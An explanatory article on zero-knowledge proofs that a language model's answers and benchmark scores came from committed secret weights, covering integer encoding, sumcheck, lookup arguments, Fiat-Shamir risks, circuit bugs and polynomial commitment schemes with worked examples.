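# Zero-knowledge proofs that an AI model's answers and benchmark scores came from committed weights

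## What does a proof of inference claim, and why would anyone want one?

A proof of inference is a cryptographic proof that running a particular AI model on a given input produces a given output. Inference means running a model after it has been trained. These proofs matter most when a model's owner keeps it secret, because they let outsiders check which model produced an answer without seeing the model.

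The weights are the secret part. They are the numbers, hundreds of billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. It uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run their models on their own machines and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send a prompt and get text back.

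### What an outsider cannot check

Suppose a developer announces that its model scored 90% on a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers. If the weights were public, anyone with enough hardware could check the score by running the benchmark again. When the weights are secret, as South, Camuto and colleagues point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), outsiders have to trust the score, and a dishonest developer could invent the individual outputs or just their average. Outsiders can sometimes repeat the test through the API, at considerable expense, but many models have no public interface, such as those that screen résumés or that police forces use internally.

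Repeating the test through the API also doesn't confirm that customers get the model that was tested. An evaluator who gets 90% has measured only the model that answered that day. Pogorelec (2026) describes this gap in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

Providers have a motive to switch models, because smaller ones cost less to run. They could also serve the advertised model with its weights rounded so coarsely that quality suffers, or send back a stored reply instead of computing a new one. *NANOZK*, which proposes a proof system for language models, raises both possibilities as well as switching models. Someone other than the provider could also be responsible. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services, which pass a prompt on to one of several models and may secretly choose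 a cheaper one, and attackers who tamper with the reply.

A provider may also degrade a model for reasons other than cost. Anthropic's terms of service prohibited using its model Claude Fable to develop frontier language models. In the system card accompanying the model's release, published in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would silently degrade Fable's behaviour if a classifier detected such use. Although Anthropic disclosed this practice, a user would have had a hard time telling from a reply whether it applied. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* concludes from this case that companies should take guarantees about what happens at inference time as seriously as their published specifications of how a model ought to behave.

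A careful customer can sometimes detect a model switch from the text alone. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested existing detection methods, including statistical comparisons of outputs and of the token probabilities that some APIs report. They tested these against providers who cheat with some care by serving a more coarsely rounded version of the model, swapping models on a random share of requests, or evading benchmarks. They describe detection from the outside as difficult.

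Cheating is hard to detect partly because honest providers also change how a model runs. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), a provider may alter the randomness with which the model picks tokens, penalise repetition or add a default prompt, all without documenting it, so an auditor has to distinguish cheating from many legitimate set-ups. *API-TAIL*'s test detects low rates of substitution with few queries while keeping false alarms under control. But statistical tests apply to a batch of replies and have some rate of error, so a customer who needs certainty about one particular reply needs another method.

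### The exact statement

In a proof of inference, the prover is the developer or provider who holds the weights and makes the proof. The verifier checks it, and can be anyone, such as a customer, an evaluator or a regulator. Before any questions arrive, the prover publishes a model commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes one exact set of weights without revealing them.

Write W for the weights, Com(W) for the commitment, x for the input and y for the output. Write A for the architecture, the public recipe that lays down which calculations the model performs and in what order. The claim is then:

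> Given A, x, y and Com(W), the prover knows weights W that open the commitment and that make A produce y on x.

To open the commitment means to hold the content that produces exactly this fingerprint. The core of the formula is older than proofs for large language models. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, a paper on image classifiers submitted to a 2024 conference, states it as the claim that the prover knows some w for which y = f(x; w). Alone, this claim would be nearly worthless to a customer, because for any single question someone can find weights that give any desired answer, for instance by building a model that gives the same reply to everything. The commitment prevents the prover from choosing weights to fit the answer, because the prover had to settle on W before the question came.

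The word "knows" also matters, because the mere existence of suitable weights would prove nothing. A fingerprint is far shorter than the weights, so an enormous number of different weight sets must share it, and some of them almost certainly produce whatever y a cheat would like. But nobody can feasibly compute a second set with the same fingerprint, so a prover who demonstrably holds a matching set must be holding the original.

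A is public, so a developer who regards its model's design as a trade secret reveals some of that secret. South and colleagues note that their system reveals the general type of network, though not the weights. A must also be definite. Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, and computers round their intermediate results, so "A produces y on x" is true or false only if A specifies how both are done.

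To make the proof, the prover needs a set of secret values called the witness, which includes the weights and every intermediate result of the run. The prover writes the computation as a set of algebraic constraints, then convinces the verifier that it knows values satisfying all of them, without revealing the values (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

The verifier relies on soundness, the property that a false statement gets an accepted proof only with negligible probability. The prover relies on zero knowledge, which means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The statement itself can still give away the weights. Suppose A multiplies the input by a single weight, and the developer commits to W = 7. On x = 3 the output is 21, and the developer can prove it. The developer cannot prove an output of 24, because that would take a weight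 of 8, which does not open the commitment. But anyone who sees the input and output can divide 21 by 3 and find the weight, even though the proof did not leak it. With billions of weights, a single reply reveals very little about them, but South and colleagues mention that someone could train a copycat model on a large collection of replies.

A zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a proof with these properties that is also short and that the verifier can check without further contact with the prover. Cryptographers say "argument" when soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, which in practice means everybody. The guarantee therefore depends on assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard to solve, but, as Xia and colleagues stress, it does not require trust in a chip maker. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge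 Proofs* points out that a third party can settle a dispute between customer and provider by checking the same proof. Because the check requires no interaction, the third party need not have been present when the model answered.

### One exchange from start to finish

In use, the pieces fit together like this:

1. The provider commits. It computes Com(W) once and publishes it together with the architecture.
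2. The customer asks, by sending the input x.
3. The provider answers with a proof. It runs the model on x, obtains y, and uses the witness from that run to make a proof, usually written π. It sends both y and π.
4. The customer checks. A verifying program takes A, x, y, Com(W) and π and either accepts or rejects. It never needs the weights.

South and colleagues recommend a "predict, then prove" approach for many settings, in which the customer gets the answer immediately and the proof seconds, minutes or longer afterwards. If the stakes are high, the customer can wait for the proof before acting on the answer.

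Suppose the provider answers with a cheaper model, whose weights are W′. It can prove that W′ produced the reply, but W′ does not open the published commitment, so the check fails. The check also fails if the provider used the right model but a middleman changed a word of the reply in transit, because the proof is for a different y. A provider can also decline to send any proof. The customer then knows only that the answer is unproven, and whether declining has consequences depends on a contract or a law.

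FlashProve, the prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, follows this pattern for a language model with 400 billion weights.

### An answer, a score and a verdict

People who discuss these proofs easily slide between three claims:

- "This answer came from the committed model."
- "The committed model scored s on test T."
- "The committed model is good", or "safe".

The claim about an answer is the formal statement above, and a zkSNARK can prove it. A zkSNARK can also prove a claim about a score, because a score is the result of a computation. If T consists of N questions with known answers, then s is the share of them that A, run with W, answers correctly. The developer can prove each of the N outputs against the same Com(W) and let the verifier count the correct ones, or prove the count as well. The proofs must cover every question in T and use the same fingerprint throughout.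 Otherwise the developer could leave out the failures or use a different specialist model for each question.

Neither of these claims implies the other. A proved score shows that the developer holds weights that achieve it. South and colleagues consider this enough to confirm a scientific result but not enough for a model in use, because the developer might serve different weights. The customer therefore also needs a proof that their answer came from weights with the same fingerprint as those in the proof of the score. A developer can also commit to a mediocre model and truthfully prove that every answer came from it, because a commitment fixes the weights but doesn't show how good they are.

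A proof of inference can't establish that a model is good or safe, because it only covers what the model produces on given inputs, and nobody knows how to define good or safe in those terms. A developer can prove a score on a safety test, and someone who cannot see the weights can then rely on that score as a fact about the committed model. They must still judge how well the test measures safety. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system with respectable overall accuracy that turns out, on closer analysis, to work much better on white and male faces. A proof of the overall accuracy would be valid but would not reveal this disparity.

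Early publicity for the technique blurred the distinction between proving which weights produced a result and proving that those weights are good. In April 2023 the computer scientist Daniel Kang pointed out, in a post that Fortune (2023) reproduced, that Twitter had released the code of its recommendation algorithm but not its weights. "How can we trust it?" Kang asked, and offered a zero-knowledge proof as the way to verify the algorithm. Such a proof can show that a ranking of posts came from the weights Twitter committed to, but it can't show that those weights rank posts fairly, which is what most people would want to know before trusting the algorithm.

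### What proponents want to use the proofs for

The proposed uses nearly all start from the claim about a single answer:

- Customers of a routing service could detect model substitution, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, by checking that they got the model they paid for.
- Independent evaluators could confirm that the model they tested is the one that the company has deployed, and notice when a modified version has made their results obsolete.
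- Developers could discover that someone has tampered with one of their inference servers, a use that Razzaq (2026) lists in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.
- Readers could verify the provenance of a text that somebody attributes to a certain model.
- Regulators could check compliance with rules, for instance a rule that companies may serve only approved models.

Anthropic also suggests that the proofs could help verify "pacing" requirements, which would limit how fast companies develop the most capable models. In Razzaq's summary, a regulator could confirm that hardware is serving inference, and a chip doing that is presumably not training the next model. This use is more demanding than the others because a valid proof shows that someone ran the committed model on x, but doesn't by itself show what the other chips in the building were doing. A regulator would have to combine many proofs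 with knowledge of how much hardware there is and how much work it can do.

The prover bears nearly all the cost of these proofs, while most of the benefit goes to others. The case of the tampered server is important because it could give the prover its own reason to produce them. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers have an incentive to adopt verifiable inference to protect their models against insiders and against tampering during deployment. It cites Anthropic's public commitment to build a prototype that would "sign" a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights.

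## How does a run of a neural network become a proof?

Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication. Each layer takes a grid of numbers that represents the text so far, called the activations, and multiplies it by grids of weights. Between these multiplications, the model applies a few functions that aren't sums or products. GELU and SiLU apply a smooth curve to each number, softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and normalisation rescales a list to a standard size.

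A proof system turns the run into equations and tests random combinations of them. If even one equation is false, a random combination of all of them is almost certainly false too, so one test can replace checking billions of equations separately.

### Rewriting the model in whole numbers

These proofs use equations between whole numbers, while computers normally run language models in floating-point arithmetic, a binary form of scientific notation that rounds after almost every operation. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* notes that imitating that rounding inside a proof takes an enormous amount of computation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a prover for models with about 32 billion weights, adds that floating-point results shift slightly with the GPU program, the number of requests the server processes together and the order of additions. If this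 changes one token, every later token changes too, so the claim to be proved wouldn't be definite.

Developers therefore prove an integer version of the model, which behaves a little differently from the original. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which replaces each real number x with x·2^s, rounded down, for a chosen scale exponent s. With s = 8, a weight of 0.7231 becomes 185 and an activation of 1.5 becomes 384. Their product, 71,040, includes the scale factor of 256 twice, so the prover must divide by 256 once to remove the extra factor. The prover supplies a quotient of 277 and a remainder of 128, and the equations require that 277·256 + 128 = 71,040 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 255.

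All of this arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and then wrap around to 0, and p − k represents −k. Arithmetic modulo a prime forms a finite field, a number system that allows division by anything except zero, which the random tests below require. However, because numbers wrap around, a prover could replace a true result of p + 5 with 5, which satisfies the same equation.

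Older systems keep values from wrapping around modulo the prime by using primes of about 254 bits, far larger than any value in the model. Newer ones use small primes because they make the arithmetic faster. Solberg's prime, p, is 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, about 2.1 billion, and a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach 2^29. Solberg therefore attaches a bound to every equation and proves that, within these bounds, an equation holds modulo p exactly when it holds for ordinary integers. When the model picks tokens at random, Sable takes the seed from a number that the customer supplies, so the provider can't try many seeds and keep the reply it likes.

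### Recording the run

The prover next runs the integer version and records the witness, which includes the weights, the activations, every quotient and remainder from the rescaling steps, and many bookkeeping values for the tables described below. Solberg counts about 6 × 10^11 values in the witness for running Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on a sequence of 16,384 tokens. That is nearly twenty values per weight.

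Proving the model's run token by token would repeat a lot of work. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by proving that the finished sequence is correct. One pass over the prompt and reply together gives the model's prediction at every position, and the prover only has to show that each token of the reply follows from the prediction before it.

### Proving a matrix product with sumcheck

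Sumcheck is a protocol that reduces a claim about a very large sum to a check at one random point. For example, suppose p = 101, a matrix A of activations has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a matrix B of weights has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The prover wants to convince the verifier that C = AB.

**Squeeze C into one number.** The verifier picks two random numbers, say s = 2 and t = 3, and blends the four entries of C:

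C(s, t) = (1−s)(1−t)·19 + (1−s)t·22 + s(1−t)·43 + st·50

At s = 2 and t = 3, the formula gives 38 − 66 − 172 + 300 = 100. If s and t are each 0 or 1, it returns one of the original entries. Mathematicians call this formula the multilinear extension of the matrix.

If C = AB, the blended entry of C must equal a blended row of A times a blended column of B. The blended row is −1·(1, 2) + 2·(3, 4) = (5, 6), and the blended column is −2·(5, 7) + 3·(6, 8) = (8, 10). Their product is 5·8 + 6·10 = 100, which matches the blended entry of C. The claim about the whole matrix is now a claim about one sum, but the verifier can't compute that sum because it has access to neither A nor B.

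In the sumcheck round, the prover draws a line through the two row entries, a(X) = 5 + X, and another through the two column entries, b(X) = 8 + 2X. The prover multiplies the lines and sends the product, g(X) = 40 + 18X + 2X², whose values at X = 0 and X = 1 are the two terms of the sum. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, picks a random r, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144, which is 43 modulo 101.

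Only the claim at one point, a(4)·b(4) = 43, remains to be checked. The true values are a(4) = 9 and b(4) = 16, and 9·16 = 144, which equals 43 modulo 101.

A sum of two terms takes one round. A sum of 2^m terms takes m rounds, because each round replaces one binary digit of a term's position with a random number, which halves the number of terms. For rows with 4,096 entries, the prover sends twelve short polynomials, one per round.

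Now suppose the prover claims that the top-left entry of C is 20. The blended value becomes 102, which is 1 modulo 101. The true polynomial adds up to 100 and would fail immediately, so the prover has to send a false one.

| Step | True product | Top-left entry changed to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Blended value of C | 100 | 102 = 1 |
| Polynomial from the prover | 40 + 18X + 2X² | 41 + 18X + 2X² |
| Value at 0 plus value at 1 | 100, passes | 102 = 1, passes |
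| Value at r = 4 | 43 | 145 = 44 |
| a(4)·b(4) | 43, accept | 43, reject |

A cleverer cheat would choose a false polynomial that agrees with the true one as often as possible. Two different quadratics agree in at most two places, so the false one passes for at most 2 of the 101 possible values of r. The cheat could also escape detection earlier if s and t happen to hide the changed entry, which again has a chance of at most 2 in 101. The total chance of escaping detection is therefore at most 4/101, or about 4%.

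The general formula, for matrices with 2^a rows, 2^b columns and sums of 2^m terms, is

soundness error ≤ (a + b + 2m) / |F|

where |F| is the number of values from which the verifier draws its random numbers. If all three dimensions are 4,096, the numerator is 48. With Solberg's prime the error would be about 1 in 44 million, which is too high for a cheat who can keep trying. Sable therefore draws these random numbers from an extension field, whose elements are groups of four ordinary ones and number about 2^124. The error for one product falls to 48/2^124, roughly 2 × 10^−36. A full proof contains many such checks, along with lookups and commitments that have their own errors. Solberg puts the soundness error for Sable's protocol at 2^−103, or about 10^−31. That figure counts 30 bits from a computing puzzle that the prover must solve.

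### Proving softmax, GELU and normalisation with tables

GELU has no exact formula in sums and products, but an 8-bit input can take only 256 values, so the two sides can agree on a public table listing each input with its correct output. A lookup argument then proves that every input-output pair in the run appears in the table. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for auditing training, uses this method for GELU, SiLU and the simpler function ReLU.

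A common lookup argument, LogUp, first merges each pair into a single number with a random multiplier and then compares two sums of fractions. Suppose the run used the values 3, 3 and 5, and the table holds 3, 4 and 5. For a random α the verifier wants to see

1/(α−3) + 1/(α−3) + 1/(α−5) = 2/(α−3) + 0/(α−4) + 1/(α−5)

The numerators on the right are counts that the prover supplies. If the run had used a 7, the left side would contain 1/(α−7), and no choice of counts could make the two sides equal except at a few unlucky values of α. The prover can prove the two sums by sumcheck.

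The counts are also numbers modulo p, so if an illegitimate value such as 7 turns up exactly p times, it contributes p/(α−7), which is zero, and goes undetected. Solberg's 16,384-token run makes about 7 × 10^11 lookups, more than three hundred times p, so Sable splits them into chunks of about a billion and counts each chunk separately.

Softmax needs the exponential function over a wide range of inputs, and a single table for 16-bit inputs would have 65,536 rows. Provers shrink it by splitting the input into digits. If x = 256u + v, then e^x is e^(256u) times e^v, so two tables of 256 rows and one multiplication can replace the large table. *VeriLoRA* (2025), on proofs of fine-tuning, reports that several small tables are much more efficient than one large one, especially for wide ranges. *zkLLMPoT* uses sumcheck to prove the multiplication of the pieces for all the attention heads of a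 layer (parallel units that each compute a softmax) in one argument. Softmax also divides by a total, which a prover can handle with a quotient and a remainder, as in rescaling.

For normalisation, the prover uses sumcheck to prove the sum of squares and looks up the inverse square root in a table. It then uses another sumcheck to prove that it multiplied every entry by that value.

### Chaining the layers

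At the end of the worked example, the verifier still needs two numbers that it can't compute, 9 and 16. The 16 is a blend of weights, so the prover opens its model commitment at the corresponding point and shows that 16 is the right value. The 9 is a blend of activations from the layer below, so the next sumcheck has to prove the claim "A blended at (2, 4) equals 9" about that layer. The proof works backwards this way from the reply to the prompt, which the customer knows.

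Cryptographers call the method GKR, after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK* (Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues, 2025) describes the same recursion in Longfellow, Google's sumcheck-based proof system. A prover who starts with a false output has to defend a false claim at every layer. Barring luck, the last claim contradicts either the real input or the committed weights.

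Some parts of a transformer (the design behind nearly all language models) take almost no work to prove in this scheme. One is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Since the blend of a sum is the sum of the blends, *zkLLMPoT* lets the verifier split the claim in two and pass both parts down without a sumcheck. The order of work also saves memory. Sable makes two passes over the model and holds the witness of at most one layer at a time.

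None of this hides the weights by itself. Each opened number, such as the 16, gives an equation in the weights, and enough equations determine them. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Systems designed to keep the witness secret add random masks. Cascudo and colleagues explain that in Longfellow, the prover commits to random numbers beforehand, adds them to its sumcheck messages, and then proves that the unmasked messages would have passed the verifier's checks.

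### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

So far the verifier has supplied random numbers in a live conversation. To produce a proof that anyone can check later, provers use the Fiat-Shamir transform, which replaces each of those random numbers with a cryptographic hash of everything sent up to that point. Nobody can predict a hash without computing it. The verifier recomputes the same hashes when it checks the proof.

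The prover must choose its polynomial before it learns r. If a cheating prover knew in advance that r = 4, it could choose a false polynomial that gives the right value at 4. The hash must therefore cover every value that affects a later check, including the public statement. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reported that the code of six proof systems, including Expander and Ceno, left public claims out of the hash. Their developers have since fixed this.

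A hash also lets a cheat practise in private, changing its messages until a lucky number comes up. Cascudo and colleagues give a bound for Longfellow. If ε is the largest error in any one round and the attacker computes T hashes of κ bits each, the chance of a false proof is at most

T·ε + 4.5·T²/2^κ

If we use Sable's 2^−103 and assume 2^60 (about a billion billion) hashes, the same arithmetic gives a chance of roughly 1 in 9 trillion. The second term is negligible with a 256-bit hash.

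### Where the hash step can fail

That bound treats the hash as a perfectly random function, but real hash functions are short public programs. Cryptographers have long known of protocols, mostly artificial, that become unsound when any real hash replaces the random function. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov extended this kind of failure to a practical proof system built on GKR. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, call the result particularly alarming because systems that secure blockchains use the same construction. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting as theory but expects no practical breaks from it, since the situations where it applies are still highly contrived.

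For proofs of inference, the result means that a soundness figure such as 2^−103 assumes the hash is as good as random for that specific protocol, and no general theorem can establish this. The known failure also depends on a prover with wide freedom to choose the computation it proves. A provider who has to prove an ordinary transformer with a published architecture has much less freedom than the user of a general-purpose system, so proofs of inference are probably among the safer uses. This isn't guaranteed, because the provider still chooses the weights, and Arnon and Yogev consider it unclear whether restricting the computation adds real security.

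Longfellow's designers responded by limiting it to one specific kind of computation and making its hash step more complex than the computation it proves. Such a complex hash step looks infeasible for a language model, whose run takes trillions of operations, and Arnon and Yogev call this approach highly impractical in general. They propose making the prover solve a puzzle before it learns each random number. The puzzle is slow to solve but quick to check, so it makes the hash step much harder for the prover and hardly slows the verifier. Cascudo and colleagues, who include Yogev, report that Longfellow also uses this defence. The formal analysis of the puzzle defence covers protocols with three messages, far fewer than sumcheck uses, and doesn't rule out attacks that exploit the inner structure of a real hash.

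A verifier who can stay online can send its own random numbers instead of using the hash, which is simpler. The public release of zkLLM, a 2024 prover for language models, works this way in the version that Xia and colleagues measured. But the record of such an exchange convinces only the verifier who took part, so it couldn't settle a dispute before a third party.

### General circuits and sumcheck provers

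Provers fall into two main families. The first compiles a model into a general-purpose circuit. Halo2, the proof system behind the tools EZKL and ZKML, arranges all values in a large grid. Some rules force the cells of a row to satisfy a fixed equation, others force two cells to be equal, and others require a group of cells to appear in a table. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* uses one such rule to check a dot product of fixed length. It splits longer dot products across several rows and uses another rule to add up the results.

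The second family applies sumcheck directly to the matrices. *zkCNN* (2021) did this for image classifiers. It proved a run of VGG16, a network with 15 million weights, in 88 seconds, and the proof took 59 milliseconds to check. zkLLM and DeepProve extended the approach to language models.

Proof systems for large models moved to sumcheck mainly because the work it adds grows more slowly with matrix size. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, and a grid needs cells for every one. A sumcheck prover computes the product in the ordinary way, and its additional work is proportional to the number of entries in the matrices, about 17 million in each. The verifier then uses its random blend to check the product. The prover also commits to less, because it doesn't need the individual multiplications as separate secret values. *A Framework for Cryptographic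 Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) compared several systems and found that zkCNN was in the top two for both proving time and memory in every experiment.

General circuits remain easier to use. EZKL automatically converts models from ONNX, a common file format, whereas developers of sumcheck provers usually design a protocol for each operation. Gailly and colleagues had to cover two kinds of normalisation and two kinds of attention to support just GPT-2 and Gemma 3. The two approaches are also becoming less distinct. Xia and colleagues note that a successor to Plonk, the design Halo2 derives from, uses sumcheck internally.

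### Why proving costs so much more than running

Proving overhead is the time spent computing the proof divided by the time the ordinary run takes. *zkComposer* (2026) measured zkGPT, a prover for GPT-2, on a machine with 192 processor cores. A 64-token reply took 95 milliseconds and its proof took 148 seconds, an overhead of about 1,560. Xia and colleagues found an overhead of 249 to 341 for one layer of a 7-billion-weight model in zkLLM. Solberg reports 41 to 50, but compares the proof with Sable's own integer engine, so those figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

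Part of the gap comes from the arithmetic. AI chips are fast because they have circuits for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. In a proof over a 256-bit field, each field multiplication takes several ordinary multiplications plus a reduction modulo the prime, and until very recently provers did not use the fastest parts of the chip. Smaller fields narrow the gap, which is why Sable uses one despite the extra work of preventing wrap-around.

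The witness, which includes the run's intermediate values, also adds to the prover's work. An ordinary run discards most of these values as soon as the next layer has used them, but the prover has to account for them all. It must encode and hash, or otherwise process, every value it commits to. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based commitment scheme that took 463 seconds on a server processor to commit to about 1.1 gigabytes of data and prove one claim about it.

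The witness also takes up a lot of memory. DeepProve needed 60 gigabytes of main memory to prove 64 tokens from a model with only 270 million weights, and 260 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens. Memory capacity was a harder limit than the time spent moving data between chips and storage, which was at most 8% of proving time where Xia and colleagues could measure it.

No single step takes up most of the time in every system, so quick fixes are unlikely. In zkLLM, computing the witness over the field took 32% to 44% of the time, while in Expander's proof of one transformer block the sumchecks took 80% to 85%. When Xia and colleagues applied four software changes to zkLLM in turn, the time only went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds, because speeding up one part slowed down another. Adding processors doesn't always help either. According to *zkComposer*, zkGPT stopped getting faster beyond 16 threads.

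### What happens when a constraint is missing

Proving takes a lot of computation, which gives developers a reason to drop checks that look superfluous, and many of them are. Xue and colleagues built a tool that removes only the checks that the rest of the circuit already implies. On circuits from EZKL and ZKML, it removed a quarter of all checks on average and cut proving time by a third.

Removing redundant constraints by hand is risky. Suppose a circuit requires that x + y = 10 and that x and y each lie between 0 and 10. Either range check is redundant, because the equation and the other check imply it. But removing both would allow x to be a million and y to be 10 minus a million.

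A missing constraint breaks soundness even if the cryptography is flawless, because the prover can then give a valid proof of the wrong statement. In the rescaling example, 71,040 divided by 256 gave 277 with remainder 128. If the circuit failed to check that the remainder is below 256, a quotient of 276 with remainder 384 would also satisfy the equation, and a prover could shift activations throughout the model. A 2026 guide by the security firm Cantina and the blockchain project ZKsync describes a real case in Polygon zkEVM, a blockchain system whose circuit compared the remainder with the wrong number and accepted that 101 divided by 10 is 9 with remainder 11. The guide also covers Plonky2, a proof library that padded incomplete lookup tables with the pair (0, 0). This padding would be harmless in a table for GELU, which maps 0 to 0, but in a table for the exponential it would let a prover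 erase terms from a softmax.

The developers fixed both faults. But a customer couldn't have noticed an exploit, because the customer sees only the proof, which would have passed. Ordinary testing is a weak defence, since tests usually run an honest prover, which never exploits such faults. Even a machine-checked proof of the protocol, which FlashProve has, doesn't cover the program that implements it.

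Xia and colleagues found a gap of this type in the refactored public code of zkLLM, a prover for language models. Nothing in that code ties the values of the weights to the claim. The verifier rejects a weight file that is too short, but the proof still passes if someone changes the weights without changing the file's length. Such a proof shows only that some model of the right shape produced the answer.

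## How are the hidden weights fixed before the proofs begin?

The zkLLM code lacked a check that the weights used in the proof match the published fingerprint. Every proof of inference needs this check, and the verifier must be able to verify it without seeing any weights.

### Why an ordinary file hash is awkward

A developer could run SHA-256, a standard hash function, over the weights and publish the 32-byte result. Nobody could feasibly find a second set of weights with the same hash. But the verifier can't recompute the hash without the weights, so the prover has to include the hash computation in the proof.

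SHA-256 shuffles and combines individual bits, which takes many constraints (equations modulo a prime). *NANOZK* gives a figure of about 25,000 constraints for SHA-256 inside a circuit. If that covers one of the 64-byte blocks in which SHA-256 processes its input, hashing a model with 7 billion one-byte weights would take about 2.7 trillion constraints. Running that model on one token takes roughly 7 billion multiplications, so the hash would need as many constraints as the model does multiplications over nearly 400 tokens.

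Cryptographers have designed hash functions for use inside proofs, such as Poseidon, which consists of additions and multiplications modulo a prime. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) tested Poseidon on seven models with at most 81 million weights. Rehashing the weights made proving 3 to 18 times slower. The prover ran out of memory on the largest model, a small version of GPT-2, on a machine with 4 terabytes of RAM.

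### Committing to a polynomial

A polynomial commitment avoids rehashing because sumcheck leaves the verifier needing only one blend of the weights. In the worked example, the weight matrix B had rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Its multilinear extension simplifies to

B(X, Y) = 5 + 2X + Y

At (4, 3), B(X, Y) equals 16, the number the verifier couldn't compute. With a polynomial commitment, the developer publishes a fingerprint of B(X, Y) before any question arrives. Later the prover sends 16 with an opening proof, which shows that the committed polynomial equals 16 at (4, 3).

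One point is enough, as in sumcheck, because the verifier picks it at random after the prover has committed. If the prover had used a 6 instead of the 5, the value at (4, 3) would be 22.

The commitment must be binding, meaning nobody can feasibly open it to two different values at the same point. If the weights are secret, it must also be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the polynomial beyond the opened values. Current provers use commitments based on pairings, ordinary elliptic curves or hashes.

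### KZG, which needs a secret to set up

KZG, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, compresses a polynomial into one point on an elliptic curve. A curve point can act as a locked number. Anyone can add locked numbers or multiply them by known constants, but nobody can feasibly read them. KZG's curves also have a pairing, an operation that lets the verifier check a single multiplication between locked numbers.

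To set up the scheme, someone picks a secret number τ, publishes locked copies of 1, τ, τ² and so on, and deletes τ. Suppose τ = 10, arithmetic is modulo 101, and the weights 5, 6 and 7 are the coefficients of f(X) = 5 + 6X + 7X². The prover combines the locked powers into a locked copy of f(10), which is 58, and publishes that locked copy as the commitment.

The verifier asks for the value of f at 2, which is 45. If 45 is correct, X − 2 divides f(X) − 45 without remainder, and the quotient is 7X + 20. The prover sends a locked copy of the quotient's value at τ, which is 90. The verifier uses the pairing to check that 58 − 45 equals 90·(10 − 2) modulo 101. Both sides are 13.

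A prover who instead claims 46 gets a remainder and has no quotient polynomial to send. But someone who knows τ needs only a number q for which 8q = 58 − 46 = 12. That number is 52, and the verifier accepts it. Anyone who knows τ can therefore forge openings that look just like honest ones. A provider with this knowledge could commit to the advertised model and forge proofs that it produced answers that actually came from a cheaper one.

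In some prototypes, whoever generated the proof system's parameters could forge proofs. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, ran all their measurements with parameters generated on their own machine, which they point out is adequate for measuring performance but not secure. In a real service, the provider could be the one generating the parameters, and it has a motive to cheat. If the customer generated them instead, a third party couldn't rule out that the customer had forged the proof.

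To prevent this, many people build τ together in a public ceremony. Suppose the first participant picks 2 and publishes locked copies of 1, 2 and 4. The second picks 5 and multiplies them by 1, 5 and 25, which gives locked copies of 1, 10 and 100. Now τ is 10, but each participant knows only their own number. Each also proves that they updated the list correctly. Recovering τ requires every participant's number, so a verifier can rely on the result if at least one participant deleted theirs. As Lim and Yong note, the ceremony's parameters must also be for the right curve and large enough, because the list needs an entry for every coefficient of the largest polynomial.

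### Pedersen and Hyrax, which need no secret

A Pedersen commitment fixes a whole row of weights at once. The prover and verifier derive a list of curve points G₁, G₂, … from public text, so nobody knows how the points are related. The commitment to the row (5, 6) is 5·G₁ + 6·G₂, plus a random multiple of another point to hide the weights. Anyone who found a second row with the same commitment could work out how the points are related, which means solving a discrete logarithm that no ordinary computer can solve on a curve of this size.

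In Hyrax, the prover makes one such commitment for each row of the matrix. To open B at (4, 3), the verifier multiplies the first row's commitment by 1 − 4 = −3 and the second's by 4, then adds the results to get a commitment to −3·(5, 6) + 4·(7, 8) = (13, 14). The prover then shows, without revealing this combined row, that −2·13 + 3·14 = 16.

Commitments with one curve point per row are large. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes the fine-tuning prover VeriLoRA, reports sizes of 136 to 233 megabytes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. The related inner-product argument needs only one point for the whole polynomial, but the verifier's work grows with the polynomial's size. When Lycklama and colleagues generated proofs for the small GPT-2, checking took 14 milliseconds with KZG and 6.6 seconds with an inner-product argument.

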